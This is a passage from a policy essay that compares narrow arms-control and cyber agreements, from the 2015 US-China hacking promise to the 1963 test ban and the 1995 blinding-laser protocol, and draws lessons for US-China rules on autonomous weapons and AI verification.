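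The dialogue let China admit that the OPM intrusion had happened without admitting that it was responsible. China had arrested a few hackers before Xi's visit and claimed that they were connected to the intrusion. After the first meeting, Xinhua reported that the case had turned out to be criminal and not state-sponsored. The United States did not comment. Perhaps American officials accepted a false story in exchange for better behaviour, or perhaps they saw no point in arguing. Denying responsibility would be even easier after an AI incident, because a government could blame the model.

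### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on compliance comes from FireEye, an American security company that had bought Mandiant. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers the activity, from early 2013 to mid-2016, of 72 hacking groups that the company suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state. It counted 262 "network compromises", meaning cases in which someone had entered a victim's network from outside. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in other countries.

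Active compromises fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but after the agreement it saw only 13 of them break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that breaches fell 90 percent over two years. That number isn't in FireEye's text, but it fits the monthly figures.

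The decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye saw another drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. Sanger (2016) reported in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* that American intelligence officials largely shared FireEye's conclusions.

FireEye, a security vendor, could see only part of the problem. Its data came from its investigations for hacked companies and from the products and monitoring it sold. It had 3,100 customers in 67 countries in 2015, according to Weedon's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2015). The data would usually omit companies that used another vendor or never noticed an intruder. The counts for the last few months are probably too low as well, because victims can take a long time to discover a break-in and FireEye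 published in June 2016. But this delay can't explain a decline that was already under way in 2014. FireEye also profited from fear of hackers, so it had little reason to invent a decline.

Attribution was another weakness. FireEye wrote that it never had a "smoking gun". It inferred a group's location from clues such as software language settings, working hours and the servers used, some of which a careful hacker can fake. Reuters (2016) reported that FireEye and its competitor CrowdStrike were confident the Chinese government or its contractors were behind the attacks. In its own report, however, FireEye was unsure how much direction each of the 72 groups received. Some may have been criminals or patriotic volunteers, whom the promise did not cover unless the government knowingly supported them.

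Even a perfect count of break-ins would not have measured compliance, because it was unclear whether some of the break-ins FireEye saw after September 2015 violated the agreement. In the spring of 2016, three groups entered the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, but FireEye saw no theft. Another group gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company, probably to copy them off the network. Such software can guide a missile or a merchant ship, and FireEye said it could not classify cases like this without knowing who would use the data.

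### Later American findings

American officials disagreed from the beginning about whether China was complying. In November 2015, the chief of US counterintelligence, Bill Evanina, saw "no indication" that Chinese behaviour had changed, while anonymous officials told The Washington Post that the Chinese military had scaled back its theft of trade secrets. By June 2016, security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word. According to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (2016), Rice still stressed the importance of "fully adhering" to the commitments that December.

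The Trump administration at first kept the promise in place. It replaced the ministerial dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement, where the two sides repeated the 2015 wording in October 2017, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017). A month later, at the semi-official meeting, the Americans warned of "backsliding". Segal wrote that Chinese hackers seemed to be pursuing technologies with both civilian and military uses, which the agreement might not cover. The Americans asked China to respect the spirit of the promise as well as the letter.

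In a November 2018 report, the US Trade Representative went much further, saying that Chinese cyber theft had "increased in frequency and sophistication" since March of that year (quoted in FreightWaves' *USTR*). The stolen material included trade secrets, technical data and companies' negotiating positions. According to a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine (2018), the report said that China "continues" to conduct and support the theft. This reads more like an accusation that China had never stopped than that it had started again.

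The office was arguing for tariffs on Chinese goods, and it relied partly on another vendor, Carbon Black, which had recorded a sharp rise in attacks on manufacturers. A count of attacks alone does not show who carried them out or why. Still, the finding was consistent with Segal's more cautious account from a year earlier. The theft probably increased after 2017, but by how much is unclear because nobody seems to have published a count for those years comparable to FireEye's.

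### Why the theft fell

The order of events rules out the simplest explanation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | Mandiant exposes Unit 61398 |
| February 2014 | Xi takes charge of a new leading group on internet security |
| April 2014 | FireEye's data show more than 70 active compromises |
| May 2014 | The United States indicts the five officers |
| Mid-2014 | The decline begins |
| August and September 2015 | Washington threatens sanctions, and activity drops again |
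| 25 September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the promise |
| 31 December 2015 | Xi's military reorganisation puts cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force |
| May 2016 | FireEye's data show fewer than five active compromises |

The agreement can't have caused a decline that began more than a year earlier. At most, it helped keep the numbers low after Xi's visit, when Beijing no longer risked disrupting the trip. They stayed low until about the autumn of 2017, so the agreement may have had some effect.

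American pressure fits the dates better. The decline started within weeks of the indictment, and the second drop came as Washington was threatening sanctions. FireEye thought Beijing had probably taken the charges much more seriously than the many Americans who had expected them to achieve nothing. Publicity alone had less effect, since Chinese hackers were still very active fourteen months after Mandiant's report. FireEye still listed public exposure among the causes, but it had some interest in doing so because it now owned Mandiant, whose report was the best-known exposure.

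Xi had his own reasons to rein in the hackers. He was bringing scattered military cyber units under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign was aimed partly at officials who used state resources for private gain. An officer who hacked an American manufacturer in the evenings and sold the files to a local factory would have been an obvious target. The largest reform came too late to have started the decline in hacking, but the anti-corruption campaign and the new leading group came early enough. Reorganisation could also explain why hacking later recovered, because moving offices and changing commanders may disrupt units for a year or two but leave them more capable.

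Part of the fall may also have come from hackers becoming stealthier, which lowers a vendor's count even if they steal just as much. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but "more focused, calculated", though it found no coordinated change of methods. One group replaced its tools after a report exposed them, while another kept attacking chemical companies with the same tools for two years. Others changed targets. A researcher at Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, told Reuters that a group which had been attacking the American energy sector was now working on Russian and other former Soviet governments.

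Pressure and reorganisation together probably explain most of the fall, and no public data can separate their effects. The agreement was useful for about two years because it let Xi present something he was already partly doing as a shared principle, and gave Obama a reason not to impose sanctions that might have ended the cooperation. By November 2018 the United States had put tariffs on a large share of Chinese goods anyway, so China had much less to gain by limiting commercial cyber theft. But the warnings of backsliding had started before the tariffs, which suggests that Beijing was already testing how much the agreement's wording allowed.

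## Two narrow weapons treaties: the 1963 test ban and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers

The 2015 promise on commercial hacking was hard to police because nobody outside a government could see what it did with stolen files. The negotiators of two earlier weapons treaties faced similar problems and left out what they could not check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but kept the right to test underground. In 1995 the members of the CCW, including the United States and China, banned the use of lasers designed to blind people but not their production.

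### Why a full test ban stalled

Between 1953 and 1958 the three nuclear powers set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). In 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and public fear of radioactive dust grew worldwide. The three governments stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 and began negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva.

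That summer, scientists from both sides had concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, a fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It would also detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when inspectors could visit a suspicious site.

Underground tests raised the question of on-site inspections because their tremors can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. American officials wanted inspectors to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory each year. They put this at 20 inspections, which implies about a hundred such tremors a year. The table draws on Burr and Montford, a chronology in Time and the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

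| Date | American figure (inspections a year) | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

If a country hid five tests among a hundred tremors and inspectors picked sites at random, 20 visits would give them about a two in three chance of reaching at least one test. Seven visits would give them about a three in ten chance, and three visits about one in seven. Real inspectors would have done better because they would have gone to the most suspicious sites. The two sides were therefore quite close by early 1963, and Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the Soviets agreed on how inspectors would work.

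A misunderstanding made the bargaining harder. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke informally twice with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. Dean remembered suggesting eight to ten inspections, but the Soviets apparently understood two to four. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy to accept the supposed offer, which Kennedy said nobody had made.

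Both governments also cared about what inspections would reveal besides nuclear tests. President Eisenhower had liked inspections partly because they would open Soviet society to outside observers, so the Soviet complaint about spying had some basis. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", a concern that a better procedure for choosing sites would not have resolved.

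### Tests that each side could detect for itself

Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion in the air from far away. The wind carries radioactive debris across borders, where aircraft can collect some on filters, and the blast sends out pressure waves and a radio pulse. Water carries the sound of an underwater explosion over great distances. Satellites can monitor for radiation from a test in space, and the United States launched its first satellites for this purpose a week after the treaty took effect.

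An underground explosion usually leaves its debris in the rock, so a distant observer can detect little except the tremor. Once the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban, they no longer needed on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Each government could rely on its own aircraft, satellites and listening posts.

The final talks began in Moscow on 15 July 1963. Khrushchev opened by refusing all inspections, including the two or three he had offered before, so the delegations turned to an American and British draft from the previous August that left out underground tests. Two days later they settled the main dispute over its text when the Americans gave up an exception for peaceful explosions and the Soviets accepted a right to withdraw. The Soviets had also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two military blocs, but they agreed not to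 make the test ban depend on it.

The delegates initialled the text on 25 July, ten days after talks began. The three governments signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it took effect on 10 October.

Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in ten days, but the United States had been suggesting a ban of this kind since 1959, and Khrushchev had rejected it until the late spring of 1963. The change was mostly political. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev called Kennedy's June speech on reducing Cold War tensions the best by any president since Roosevelt. The negotiators could write a narrow treaty quickly once their leaders wanted one, but for four years its narrowness alone hadn't persuaded Khrushchev.

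### Underground testing and China's refusal

The 1963 treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which probably saved many lives. A 2001 US government study tentatively concluded that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone.

The treaty did much less to slow the arms race, because testing moved underground and became routine. By the usual counts, the United States and the Soviet Union together carried out about 1,300 underground tests, the great majority after the treaty. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the treaty only on conditions that included further testing. Some underground tests leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders, which the treaty also forbids. The two governments avoided publicly criticising each other for these leaks, according to documents published by the National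 Security Archive (2013).

The 1963 negotiators put off the problem of underground tests, and the delay lasted much longer than many of them had hoped. Governments did not complete a comprehensive test ban until 1996. The United States and China both signed it, but neither has ratified it.

China refused to join the 1963 treaty and had good reason to think the treaty was partly aimed at Beijing. Kennedy and his advisers regarded a Chinese bomb as a serious threat and expected a test ban either to increase pressure on China or to isolate it. They also considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese nuclear programme. Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to sound out the Soviets on the idea, but Khrushchev did not respond. At about the same time, Deng Xiaoping attacked Soviet policy in talks between Chinese and Soviet officials.

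China exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. It still hadn't signed the treaty when the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* was written, though by then it tested only underground.

China would help write any agreement with the United States on autonomous weapons, so it could not see the text as a trap in the same way. Other countries still might. Russia and Israel also build such weapons, and a rule that only the United States and China had written would give them little reason to limit their own.

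### What the laser protocol bans

Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross who took part in the laser negotiations, describes them article by article in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). She writes that the protocol forbids governments to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions, or to transfer such weapons to anyone else. Permanent blindness means an incurable and seriously disabling loss of sight, worse than 20/200 when measured with both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight can see from 200.

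Armies may still use lasers to measure the distance to a target, guide bombs or damage an enemy's sensors. The ban does not cover accidental blinding by these lasers, though governments must take feasible precautions against it, including training their troops. Dazzlers, which blind a person only temporarily, are also legal, and American forces used them in Iraq (Crootof, 2015, *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*). The protocol even allows lasers that kill people. Crootof calls this distinction between blinding and killing "morally bizarre", though she explains it by what states were willing to give up.

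The exception for optical equipment leaves a gap. A laser aimed at binoculars passes through the lenses into the user's eyes without damaging the lenses. Doswald-Beck argues that this would be deliberate blinding and therefore illegal. But the protocol protects only the naked eye and eyes with glasses or contact lenses, so a government could plausibly disagree.

The negotiators disagreed over the word "specifically". The Americans said it covered weapons that had blinding as one of several functions, while the French took it to mean "exclusively" and the British preferred "primarily". The Red Cross delegate persuaded them to write the American meaning into the text. The rule still depends on purpose, as the 2015 hacking promise did, but a weapon's purpose is easier to establish than that of a break-in because the manufacturer produces drawings, test reports and sometimes a sales leaflet.

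Ten states also wanted to ban the production of blinding lasers. Four states objected that this would require verification, and the chairman agreed that it would need intrusive checks. The delegates left production out of the protocol, much as the negotiators in Moscow had left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban. The protocol bans use and transfer without any verification, and it does not prevent development or stockpiling, according to FAS.

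### The American and Chinese laser programmes

Both countries had weapons that the protocol might affect. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) cites estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on battlefield laser weapons, none of which it had fully fielded. The United States had sent two types, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War but had not used them.

The American system closest to production was the Laser Countermeasure System, which soldiers would mount on an M16 rifle. The army called it a weapon against enemy sensors but said it could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet away. The army planned for about 2,500 of them.

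China's state-owned arms company Norinco was more open about the purpose of its laser. In March 1995 it exhibited a tripod-mounted model, the ZM-87, at an arms fair in Manila. In a leaflet, Norinco advertised the laser's ability to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of an enemy soldier. The company specified a range of two to three kilometres for injuring the naked eye.

In January 1995 the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose any protocol. Army lawyers had concluded in 1988 that blinding enemy soldiers with lasers was lawful. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry in July asking him to support a ban.

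The United States reversed its position abruptly. On 31 August the Pentagon signed a contract for 50 prototypes of the rifle-mounted system. The next day Perry prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and backed negotiations on a ban. On 5 October the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the rifle-mounted system, the most important of the existing programmes, although Human Rights Watch had suspected Perry of wording the policy to save them all. CCW members adopted the protocol on 13 October, with a definition that drew heavily on Perry's wording.

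China had expressed no view on a laser ban before the conference, except that delegates should concentrate on landmines. On the second day, it said it was ready to negotiate. It later opposed a German draft as too weak, because the draft would not have covered a soldier who blinded someone without orders. After the conference, there were signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from the market.

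The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998 and has 109 parties, according to the UN status list in vLex's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. China accepted it in November 1998, but the United States waited until January 2009. For more than 13 years before that, the American commitment rested mainly on the Pentagon's own policy. Crootof wrote in 2015 that no country had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict.

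### Why the laser ban passed

The 1995 ban was meant to prevent blindness, which everyone could imagine even though few people knew much about battlefield lasers. The Red Cross used this in a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The rule's simplicity also helped governments. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares many past attempts to restrict weapons and finds that clear lines such as "no gas" work better, because each side knows what to expect from the other.

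Autonomous weapons don't cause a distinctive kind of injury. A munition that chooses its own target leaves the same wounds as one guided by an operator. People are troubled by how the weapon made the decision, which a photograph of the victim can't show. Rosert and Sauer (2020) also point out in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that the same machine can have more autonomy for one task than for another, so it is hard to describe the category to be banned in a sentence.

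The laser ban also required militaries to give up little. Perry found hardly any support for blinding weapons among senior officers, and Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for them. Smoke and dust weakened the beam, and a gunner had trouble telling whether he had hit anything. Armies had cheaper and more reliable ways to disable enemy soldiers, and the most useful military lasers remained legal.

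The comparison with autonomous weapons is weakest on military value, which Scharre and Lamberth consider the most important influence on whether states want a restriction. Autonomous weapons can keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio links, can react faster than a person, and may need fewer operators. A Pentagon review in 1995 could conclude that the armed forces did not need blinding lasers, but a similar American or Chinese review of autonomous weapons would almost certainly conclude the opposite.

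Few armies had deployed blinding lasers, which made them easier to give up. The British navy put a laser for dazzling pilots on some ships in the early 1980s but had since stopped using it. There were also reports of laser eye injuries in the Iran-Iraq War. No country is believed to have fielded such weapons in large numbers.

The landmine talks at the same conference show how much this probably mattered. The delegates had come to Vienna mainly to strengthen the rules on landmines, which armies had used for generations. Those talks broke down, and the delegates finished only the laser protocol, according to SIPRI. Two years later, a group of governments banned anti-personnel landmines in a treaty negotiated outside the UN. China did not take part, and the United States tried to weaken the text.

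Autonomous weapons are much more like landmines than blinding lasers, because militaries already use them. Ships' automatic guns and radar-hunting munitions are in service, and the United States is planning a command for autonomous warfare. Governments banned blinding lasers before anyone had them. It is too late to do that for autonomous weapons in general, though some types may still be rare enough for such a ban.

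### The argument over the analogy

Campaigners have used the laser protocol as a model since the CCW began discussing autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) argued that governments had banned blinding lasers before the weapons could cause suffering, partly to avoid an arms race. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 paper written for CCW delegates, makes the comparison in much more detail.

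Much of that paper concerns public conscience and danger to civilians, but its point about the spread of weapons is more likely to persuade a defence ministry. Red Cross experts predicted in 1991 that rich countries would keep their lead in blinding lasers for at most 20 or 30 years, after which any army or terrorist group could have a cheap version. According to Human Rights Watch, this reasoning helped convince armed forces that they would be safer if nobody had the weapon. The United States and China could make the same calculation about small autonomous drones, which a militia could use against either of them, although they would be giving up far more than they did in 1995.

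Human Rights Watch also uses the protocol to answer the fear that a ban would hold back useful technology. After 1995, armies went on guiding bombs with lasers, and surgeons began routinely using lasers to correct eyesight. A ban on some autonomous weapons likewise would not have to stop work on self-driving cars. The argument is convincing for civilian technology but less so for weapons, because software that helps a drone's operator find a tank could also let the drone attack without the operator's approval.

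Crootof rejects the comparison. She combines her own historical study with one by another legal scholar, Sean Watts, into a list of twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. They include other ways to achieve the same military aim, a clear and narrow scope, and a way to identify violations. Crootof finds that only one of the twelve, the involvement of civil society, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. The laser ban met many of them.

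Human Rights Watch accepted that autonomous weapons would change war far more than blinding lasers, but argued that this made a ban more urgent. Crootof replies that its paper fails to consider how the same difference affects states' willingness to give the weapons up. She is right, because a weapon's potential to transform war gives generals as good a reason to oppose a ban as it gives outsiders to want one.

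Rosert and Sauer want binding rules, as the campaigners do, but think the campaign has copied earlier ones too closely. They would replace the call for a ban with a positive duty to keep humans in control of weapons, so that negotiators would not have to define a whole class of machines. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) combines the two ideas in its summary, which proposes requiring meaningful human control and banning weapons that operate without it.

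A duty of this kind might also last longer than a ban on a particular technology. A commentary in Just Security criticises the laser protocol because better treatments for blindness may undermine the reasons for it. That objection seems weak, since nobody would want to depend on a future cure. It is stronger for autonomous weapons, because their software changes every few months and a list of forbidden features could soon be out of date.

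Crootof's case against a ban on all autonomous weapons is very strong, but the laser protocol banned only laser weapons designed to blind people. A closer equivalent would be a ban on one kind of autonomous weapon, perhaps those that target people. The public could easily understand that rule, and armies would have less to give up because many of the best-known systems attack missiles, radars or vehicles. The military value of weapons that target people would still be a serious obstacle, particularly for an army that expects to use drones against infantry.

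China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons is modeled on the laser protocol, but it would not require either country to give up a weapon it is known to have. In 1995, by contrast, the United States cancelled a weapon it had just signed a contract for, and China apparently stopped selling one it had exhibited a few months earlier.

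## Why narrow topics are easier, and when they are not

Narrow agreements between rivals have a mixed record. The 1963 test ban and the 1972 rules for warships have lasted more than half a century, but the 2015 promise on commercial hacking held for only about two years.

| Case | Scope | Form | Means of checking | What each side gave up | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Treaty | Each side's own instruments | Those tests, but not underground ones | Yes |
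| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Conduct of warships and aircraft | Binding agreement | Crews see breaches; yearly review | Near misses as a way to frighten the other side | Yes |
| Laser protocol, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind | Treaty | None | The US cancelled a weapon; China apparently stopped selling one | Yes |
| US-China maritime talks and rules, 1998 to 2015 | Conduct of warships and aircraft | Talks, then non-binding rules | Crews see breaches | Little on paper | China halted the talks from 2022 to 2024 |
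| US-China defence hotline, 2008 | Calls in a crisis | Agreed link | The caller knows if nobody answers | Nothing | Yes, but China often doesn't answer |
| US-China cybersecurity group, 2013 | Hacking | Working group | None | Nothing | Ten months |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Theft of trade secrets to help companies | Same sentence in two lists | Spies and security companies | China: such theft; US: the sanctions it had threatened | About two years |
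| Lima statement, 2024 | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Same phrase in two readouts | None | China: an option it had no apparent plan to use; US: nothing | No known breach |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | Warnings of AI incidents | Agreed, not known to operate | Not settled | Nothing | Too early to say |
| Humans in military decisions, 2026 | "Major" operations, or all decisions | One American official's account | None | Nothing | Too early to say |

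The table makes narrow topics look easier than they are because it leaves out proposals that failed, such as a 2023 US proposal that the two countries notify each other of missile launches.

Two comparisons are fairer because, in each, the same governments discussed a narrower and a wider subject at about the same time. In 1963 they finished a partial test ban in ten days, while a full ban took another 33 years. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers at a conference where the talks on landmines broke down. But landmines were also a narrow subject, so the second comparison is better evidence about military value than about scope.

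### The reasons for starting narrow

A narrow subject usually involves fewer agencies. The American and Soviet navies wrote their rules for ships in only two sessions, and could mostly carry out those rules themselves. China sent officials from six ministries and other bodies to the 2024 Geneva meeting on AI in general, which settled almost nothing. But a small group may lack the power to commit anyone, as the cybersecurity group did before Xi sent an envoy. Autonomous weapons would involve fairly few agencies, since the Pentagon and the Chinese military could handle most of the subject between them, but neither leads the present AI Dialogue.

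It also helps if both sides fear the same thing and can describe it in a few words. Sailors could picture a collision, and the public of the 1950s could picture fallout. Commercial hacking hurt American companies and helped Chinese ones, so the two governments shared no danger until Washington threatened sanctions. With autonomous weapons, the shared danger would be that two machines react to each other and start a fight neither government wanted. Officials can describe this easily, but no well-known accident has made it vivid.

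The US and China also share fears about AI beyond narrow topics. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents on AI in general and found common ground, including worries about unreliable systems. This is a useful guide to what officials could discuss, but weaker evidence of what they could agree on, because a government can write down a worry without committing to anything.

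Narrow talks may also expose fewer secrets. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the American research institute IAPS, warns that even unofficial talks on advanced AI could reveal what a country's systems can do. Discussing how a destroyer signals a turn carries little of that risk. But the risk depends on where the secrets are. The targeting software of a single missile is a very narrow subject, yet an army would guard it more closely than almost anything else it owns.

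A rule on one use of AI does not restrict the race to build better models. This matters to a president who has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Lonergan). The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to a UN panel's figures in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A cap on large training runs would therefore affect the two countries very differently, while a rule that a person must approve each strike would not change those shares.

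A narrow rule can still affect who leads, as China saw in 1963, when three nuclear powers wrote a test ban before China had a bomb. A rule on autonomous weapons might decide who has the advantage in a war over Taiwan even if it doesn't affect the AI race.

### Linkage

Supporters of narrow talks often hope to keep them apart from disputes over chips, trade and Taiwan. Of the reasons for starting narrow, this one has the least support in the US-China record. China has suspended three sets of talks with limited subjects: the cybersecurity group in 2014 over criminal charges, the maritime talks in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the arms control talks in 2024 over weapons sales to the island. China-US Focus, a website based in Hong Kong, says the AI talks similarly tend to stall over American technology restrictions and sanctions.

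A government that wants to show anger may even find a narrow forum an attractive target, because it can stop a committee that has produced little without hurting itself much. In 2022 China suspended talks with the United States on safety at sea but kept trading with it. The American-Soviet naval review, by contrast, survived the invasion of Afghanistan mainly because both navies found it useful.

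Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. In November, Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit, but the summit still went ahead. This fits the view of Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who, according to Brookings, wants tighter export controls and doesn't think they would preclude cooperation on AI safety. One summit is weak evidence, though, and Beijing had other reasons to protect it, including a trade truce that expires in January.

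Linkage can also produce an agreement, as the American threat of sanctions did in 2015. If officials managed to isolate a working group on weapons from all other issues, they would also remove any pressure on it to produce results.

### How much inspection a deal needs

Some subjects would be difficult even if nobody linked them to anything. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe a trade-off that applies to any limit on weapons. The inspected country has to open up enough for the other to catch it cheating. But inspectors see other things too, such as the weak points of a base. If they learn too much, their government may gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. A deal therefore needs to meet this condition:

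$$\text{inspection needed} < \text{inspection tolerated}$$

The bargaining over underground nuclear tests failed this condition, because the Americans always wanted more inspections than the Soviets would allow.

Coe and Vaynman's model, slightly simplified here, also shows what determines the inspection needed. Suppose a country considers building a banned weapon in secret. It has a chance *p* of succeeding within a year, and success would leave it better off by *G* than getting caught. The attempt costs *k*. The deal is worth *S* to the country, again compared with getting caught, and the other side has a chance *d* of detecting an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. The country loses the deal if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if it fails and the other side notices. Cheating doesn't pay if

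$$[p + d(1-p)]\,S \ge pG - k$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Consider a ban on software that lets a drone choose its own targets, with *G* = 120, *S* = 100 and *k* = 0, since changing software costs very little. If the change has an 80 percent chance of succeeding within a year, the right side is 96, and the chance of detection must be at least 80 percent. If a harder change had only a 40 percent chance of succeeding, the right side would be 48, and a detection chance of about 13 percent would be enough. Weapons that a country can build quickly need far closer monitoring than equally useful ones that take longer to build.

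The table applies the same reasoning to three kinds of agreement. A training run is the long computation that produces a new AI model.

| Invented numbers | Atmospheric nuclear test | Drone's targeting software | Very large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection needed | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| Chance without any inspectors | 95% | 5% | 40% |
| Highest chance that tolerable inspections could reach | Not needed | 20% | 65% |
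| Result | Deal without inspectors | No deal | Deal with inspectors, but only just |

The estimate for training runs is fairly high because the largest ones need huge data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, assumes that intelligence agencies probably know where these centres are. The agencies may not know what the computers are doing, and inspectors sent to find out might get close to a company's most valuable secrets.

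Cryptography could reduce that exposure by letting a company prove what its computers had done without revealing the model, but it has been slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a 2024 method that took 803 seconds to prove a single computation by a fairly small language model.

With these numbers, a rule on general-purpose AI would be easier to check than a rule on one feature of one weapon, but only for the very largest training runs. A company can train a smaller but still dangerous model in an ordinary data centre, where the chance of detection without inspectors might be as low as for the drone. Still, the breadth of a subject doesn't determine any of the numbers in the table.

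### The trade-off in earlier negotiations

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases mostly support the model. In the 1920s and early 1930s the great powers limited their large warships but not their air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, and Britain's Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships. An airliner could become a bomber quite quickly, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors in factories. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were.

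Spies could count warships more easily than they could estimate their tonnage. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, note that two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000, and that a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations. Coe and Vaynman answer that governments considered small excesses marginal. But 20 percent is not obviously small, so the naval treaties probably worked less well than Coe and Vaynman suggest.

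Better procedures can sometimes rescue a deal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles that would let American and Soviet inspectors visit almost any missile site at any time. American officials then realised that they couldn't accept such visits, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology. The treaty of 1987 relied instead on tighter procedures, including a sensor at a single factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that the sensor was necessary because two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside and the treaty banned only one of them. The missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors had a physical difference to measure.

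A treaty can hold without verification if countries would gain little by cheating. Neither the laser protocol nor the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a formal verification system. No country is known to have used blinding lasers in war, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the biological treaty as notoriously violated. In the model, *G* was small for blinding lasers because generals hardly wanted them, so the detection needed fell to zero. The same is true of the Lima statement, since neither government seems tempted to let a machine start a nuclear war.

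The model doesn't explain why the 1963 test ban took so long, since a ban on atmospheric tests could already have been verified without inspectors in 1959. Meeting the condition makes a deal possible, but leaders must also want one.

### Civilian and military versions that look alike

Political scientists have since extended this argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They consider how widely armies and companies use the technology and whether outsiders can tell the civilian and military versions apart, which affects how much inspection a deal needs. An inspector in a factory that supplies half the armed forces will learn about much more than the banned weapon, so a government will tolerate less inspection there.

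A warship is easy to tell from a cargo ship. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb, but such plants are few and mostly separate from other military work, so governments have accepted inspectors in them. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

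Drones are hard to limit by agreement because a small drone that inspects power lines may have the same motors, camera and computer as one that drops grenades, and because armies now use drones for almost everything. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar trouble in the late 1970s, when they discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one, but the Americans refused, and the talks failed.

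AI is probably the hardest case, because civilian and military software can share most of its code and will be part of many other products. But this is mainly a problem for limits on having a technology. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea instead limited how captains used their ships, regardless of what was inside them.

### Why autonomy is hard to verify

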